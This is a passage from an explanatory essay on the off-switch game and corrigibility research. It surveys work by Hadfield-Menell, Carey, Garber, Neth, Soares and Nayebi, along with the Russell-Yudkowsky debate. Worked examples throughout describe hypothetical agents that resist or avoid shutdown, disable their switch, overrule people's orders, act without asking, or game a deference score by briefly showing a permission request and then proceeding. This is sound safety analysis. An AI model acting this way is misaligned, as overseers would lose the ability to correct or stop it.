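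Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an agent that starts to make blue paperclips and sees its programmers rush to switch it off. The agent concludes that they must want either red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose it considers these equally likely, and making the right item is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.5. If the agent allows the shutdown, it expects people to pursue their goal themselves, less efficiently, for a value of perhaps 0.8, so it prefers shutdown to guessing. But if it can resist shutdown, find out which item people want and make it, it expects a value of 1.

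Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted this limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They write that if there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. For example, the taxi could learn whether the passenger gets carsick by watching them on earlier bends. If watching always gave the right answer, it would be worth 6, whereas deferring to a passenger who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.3.

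This does no harm if the taxi's conclusions are right, since it then takes the shortcut only when the passenger would like it. The danger arises when an agent's list of possible objectives leaves out the true one. In another version of the paperclip story, an agent is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of the color. It asks, people answer "red," and it makes red paperclips. If people protest, the agent can revise its belief about the color but not its belief that they want paperclips.

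Russell replied that an agent could only become certain of such a bad objective if its designers had initially given every other objective a probability of zero. An agent with a broader starting belief would gradually converge on what people want, and meanwhile would act cautiously and ask permission. He also argued that continuing to observe is a plan that people might object to, for instance if the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the agent has a reason to let people stop that too. And if the agent's candidate objectives include one that would give people 99.9% of the value of the true objective, he thinks people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

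Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that the agent can predict this point in advance. He expects any rule that people currently know how to write for learning human values to end up far from those values. A rule that worked would remove the need for correction without making the agent accept it, so if a line of code were missing, the agent would not let anyone put it back.

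A proof by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, which generalizes their block-stacking example, supports part of this answer. In the example, the person's first move suited both shapes, so the robot could not be certain from it which one the person wanted. If the person's later actions don't distinguish the goals either, the robot acts on the average of the goals, like an agent with a fixed objective.

Russell's 99.9% figure measures the error by how much value people would lose, which designers can't observe in advance. They can only see what a candidate objective includes and leaves out. An agent that keeps optimizing may eventually eliminate whatever is left out, as happens on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation site.

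Russell and Yudkowsky both accept that an agent will act on its conclusions once it has finished learning. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky is right if the agent can end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected, and Russell is right otherwise. Russell has also said that a robot that solves an assistance game is guaranteed to do people no harm on average, but only under certain assumptions about which objectives the robot initially considers possible and how it weighs them.

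### When obedience costs value

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow a plan or stop it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. The paper drops the assumption that the human always gives the best order.

Suppose a taxi passenger chooses between two routes on every trip. One route is worth 5 more to them than the other, and they pick it 80% of the time. A taxi that always obeys loses an average of 1 per trip. A taxi that has learned exactly what the passenger likes loses nothing, but it disobeys one order in five. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well as an obedient one if it infers a person's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences. The two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes.

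In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Robots working with less rational people eventually gained more from acting independently, but took longer to do so because those people's orders revealed less about what they wanted.

These advantages can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. Suppose a taxi's model includes journey time and cost but not carsickness. When a passenger orders it to take the slower, straighter road, the order looks like a mistake, and after enough trips the taxi may start overruling such orders. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do well. Milli and colleagues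 therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" also describes a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features people care about. The method applies to a simple robot that assumes people have whatever preferences would make their orders most probable. If its model is adequate, this robot should agree with nearly every person's first order. It can therefore obey for a trial period, check how often it would have followed first orders on its own, and remain obedient if that rate is well below 100%. With a trial period of ten orders, the robot did better than the same robot without one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

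### When the agent's starting assumptions are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, removes the assumption that the designer has programmed the agent's uncertainty correctly. (CIRL is short for the original name of the assistance game.) In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth

2 − 52θ

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and a correctly programmed agent has good reason to listen to the human.

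With probability 0.1, however, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty agent believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is just as uncertain about θ as before, but the risky action now looks better than the safe one in both cases, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5% of all cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the human can expect a loss overall whatever instructions they give. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent always expects to do better by continuing.

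Carey then supposes that the designer hard-codes the agent to shut down on command. The human can ask for the safe action and switch the agent off if it starts the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid the situation where the switch works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

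A large reward for shutting down makes the correctly programmed agent shut down too. Utility indifference instead gives the agent exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. In the simple version that Carey tests, this works only if avoiding the switch leaves the agent worse off. If the agent could gain slightly by avoiding it, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else, it would do so.

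The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose doesn't catch every fault either. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. Suppose, for example, that a taxi's program has a single category, "stop," for both pulling over and braking in the middle of the road. During the trial, passengers always tell it to pull over. The taxi records each order as "stop," so its predictions all match, and after the trial it brakes in the middle of the road.

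Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that still works when almost everything else has gone wrong. It would be a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that could override the rest of the agent. The agent would also need some incentive to keep the module intact, even if it were badly mistaken about what people want. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

### When the human and the agent see different things

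The off-switch game assumes that the passenger knows everything that matters about the shortcut. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and lets each player see something the other doesn't.

In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant can see which version the code is for but not which one the user has, and the user knows only the version on their computer. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

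| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2 on average. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when the code is for version 2.0. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best assistant in this example sometimes acts without permission, and the user benefits on average.

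One remedy is for the assistant to report what it sees. If it can say which version the code is for, the user can allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some games an assistant that can send one more message defers less often.

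Giving the user more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the assistant should always wait if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the user can make a finer distinction in the cases where the assistant still asks.

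Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. This is a problem for anyone relying on uncertainty to control very capable systems, which may have far more information than the people supervising them. These examples assume that the assistant has the right payoffs. In the file example, bypassing the user is a good idea because the payoff for a harmless failure really is −1. If the failure is worse than the assistant estimated, the user gets no chance to object.

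### When the agent may misread the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions three assumptions about the agent: that it maximizes expected utility, that it is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and that it learns what people actually prefer when they respond.

A small chance of misunderstanding can be enough to make an agent act without asking. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she accepts 90% of the time and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. Now suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because the line is noisy or because she isn't honest with herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5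 − 41ε, and the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

The assistant may still be willing to hear Alice's answer. If 2% of answers are misleading and Alice says no, the probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%. But booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, because she would gain much more from a hotel she liked than she would lose from one she didn't. The assistant would therefore listen to her refusal and book anyway. The theorem that information never hurts a rational agent applies to hearing the answer but, as Neth points out, deferring also requires the agent to give up the option of ignoring it.

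Neth accepts that booking looks reasonable if the assistant's starting belief is reasonable, since the stakes favor booking even though Alice's refusal is more likely than not to be correct. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, as the agent would defer anyway. If the agent's deference depends on its starting belief, designers have to get that belief right instead, which may be just as hard.

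An agent that gives special weight to the worst case can rationally avoid learning the answer, because the answer might be misleading. An agent that thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly can do the same, and Neth expects realistic agents to have this doubt, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth doesn't estimate how often real agents would refuse to defer for these reasons, but argues that a rare refusal matters if the action is irreversible. Russell's example is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

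### Ranking deference above the task

Other researchers try to make an agent accept correction whether or not it is uncertain. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. They set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

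- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to stop people from pressing it.
- It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
- Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Meeting all five at once is difficult. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares and colleagues found was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems that help explain the difficulty. They suggest that an agent whose preferences meet a few apparently harmless conditions will often interfere with the button, either by keeping people from pressing it or by getting them to press it, even when the agent has to give up something it values to do so.

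In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes giving an agent five separate scores instead of a single reward. From most to least important, the scores measure deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent adds the scores, but their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer.

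If task values lie between −20 and 20, weights of 84, 50, 42, 41 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission. Suppose the taxi is certain its passenger would like the shortcut, but the passenger gives the wrong answer half the time. Counting only deference and the task, acting is worth −84 + 10 = −74 and deferring is worth 84 + 5 = 89. The taxi therefore defers, although an agent relying on uncertainty would not. Without the limit on task values, a large enough task reward could outweigh deference, just as 11 tasks outweighed the bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction in the example from Benavoli and colleagues.

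The agent always waits, whether or not it knows more than the human and however often the human is wrong. It therefore also waits when acting would have been better. Suppose the taxi assigns probability 0.95 to the passenger liking the shortcut, and the passenger errs 20% of the time. By the taxi's figures, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so a rule of always deferring loses 1.1. But if the correct probability is 0.6, acting is worth −2 and deferring 3.2, so the rule gains 5.2. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the taxi is wrong in this way should choose the rule. The taxi can't make this calculation itself, because any such doubt would already have lowered its figure of 0.95.

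An agent can accept correction and still do harm. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. To guarantee that the agent does no harm on average in the one-step game, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average. The first assumption is hard for people to meet when they are tired or have less information than the agent.

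The deference score must also measure deference correctly. Nayebi shows that small errors in learned scores lead to only a small chance of failure, but acknowledges that learning accurate scores is still hard. An agent could exploit a learned score as it could any other reward. For example, it might earn full marks by displaying a request for permission for a tenth of a second and then going ahead. Still, checking whether an agent waited for permission seems easier than checking whether it has understood everything a person wants.

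### Why clarifying questions are indirect evidence

People often give language-model agents ambiguous instructions, so it is useful to know whether an agent notices when an essential detail is missing. An experimenter can give an agent complete and incomplete versions of the same programming task and count how often it asks for clarification. If it asks about most of the incomplete tasks and few of the complete ones, it can evidently tell the difference. This doesn't show that uncertainty about the objective produced the questions, so the experiment isn't enough to test the theory.

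A model may ask questions because its training rewarded them in similar situations. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that training has no natural place for a designer to insert uncertainty about the objective. Russell replied that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people can program more directly. Until researchers build such systems, finding that a model rarely asks questions would reveal a weakness in its training but would not refute a theorem about a different kind of agent.

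An agent that asks questions will also not necessarily accept correction. It can ask which database to use, get a clear answer, and later work around an instruction to stop. Neth's hotel assistant would listen to Alice's answer and then ignore it. Experiments on clarifying questions therefore need a second stage, in which the answer or a later correction conflicts with what the agent already had strong reason to believe.

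The off-switch game makes more specific, testable predictions. An agent that is 95% sure its plan is good should defer to someone who errs 5% of the time but not to someone who errs 15% of the time, given the taxi's payoffs. It should also defer less as it gathers evidence that its plan is good. If a language model deferred equally in all these cases, its deference would not come from the calculation in the game. This might be good for safety, since such deference would not disappear as the model learned, but researchers would need another explanation of where it came from and when it might fail.

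### What would settle the dispute

The mathematics is mostly undisputed. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer if people are reliable enough, the loss from waiting is small enough, and the agent's beliefs don't rule out the truth. The open question is how agents behave when their beliefs leave out something their designers also missed.

Researchers could test this with an agent that keeps an explicit belief about its objective, such as the Minecraft assistant AssistanceZero. They could train it only on houses and then have people try to build bridges, a goal its belief would not cover. People would correct it repeatedly, and the researchers would record how often it accepted corrections as it gained experience. They could compare it with a second assistant that ranks deference above the task and a third that simply obeys. Ideally, someone other than the assistants' designers would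 choose the goals left out of training, so that the designers could not prepare for them.

The experiment would support Russell's position if the uncertain assistant noticed that none of its candidates fitted what people were doing, became less confident and continued to accept correction. It would support Yudkowsky's if the assistant settled on the most house-like interpretation and began to override people. Comparing this assistant with the other two would show how much useful work people give up to guarantee deference. The result would be more convincing if it held for increasingly capable assistants, including some that could predict they would later stop deferring and had a way to avoid shutdown until then.
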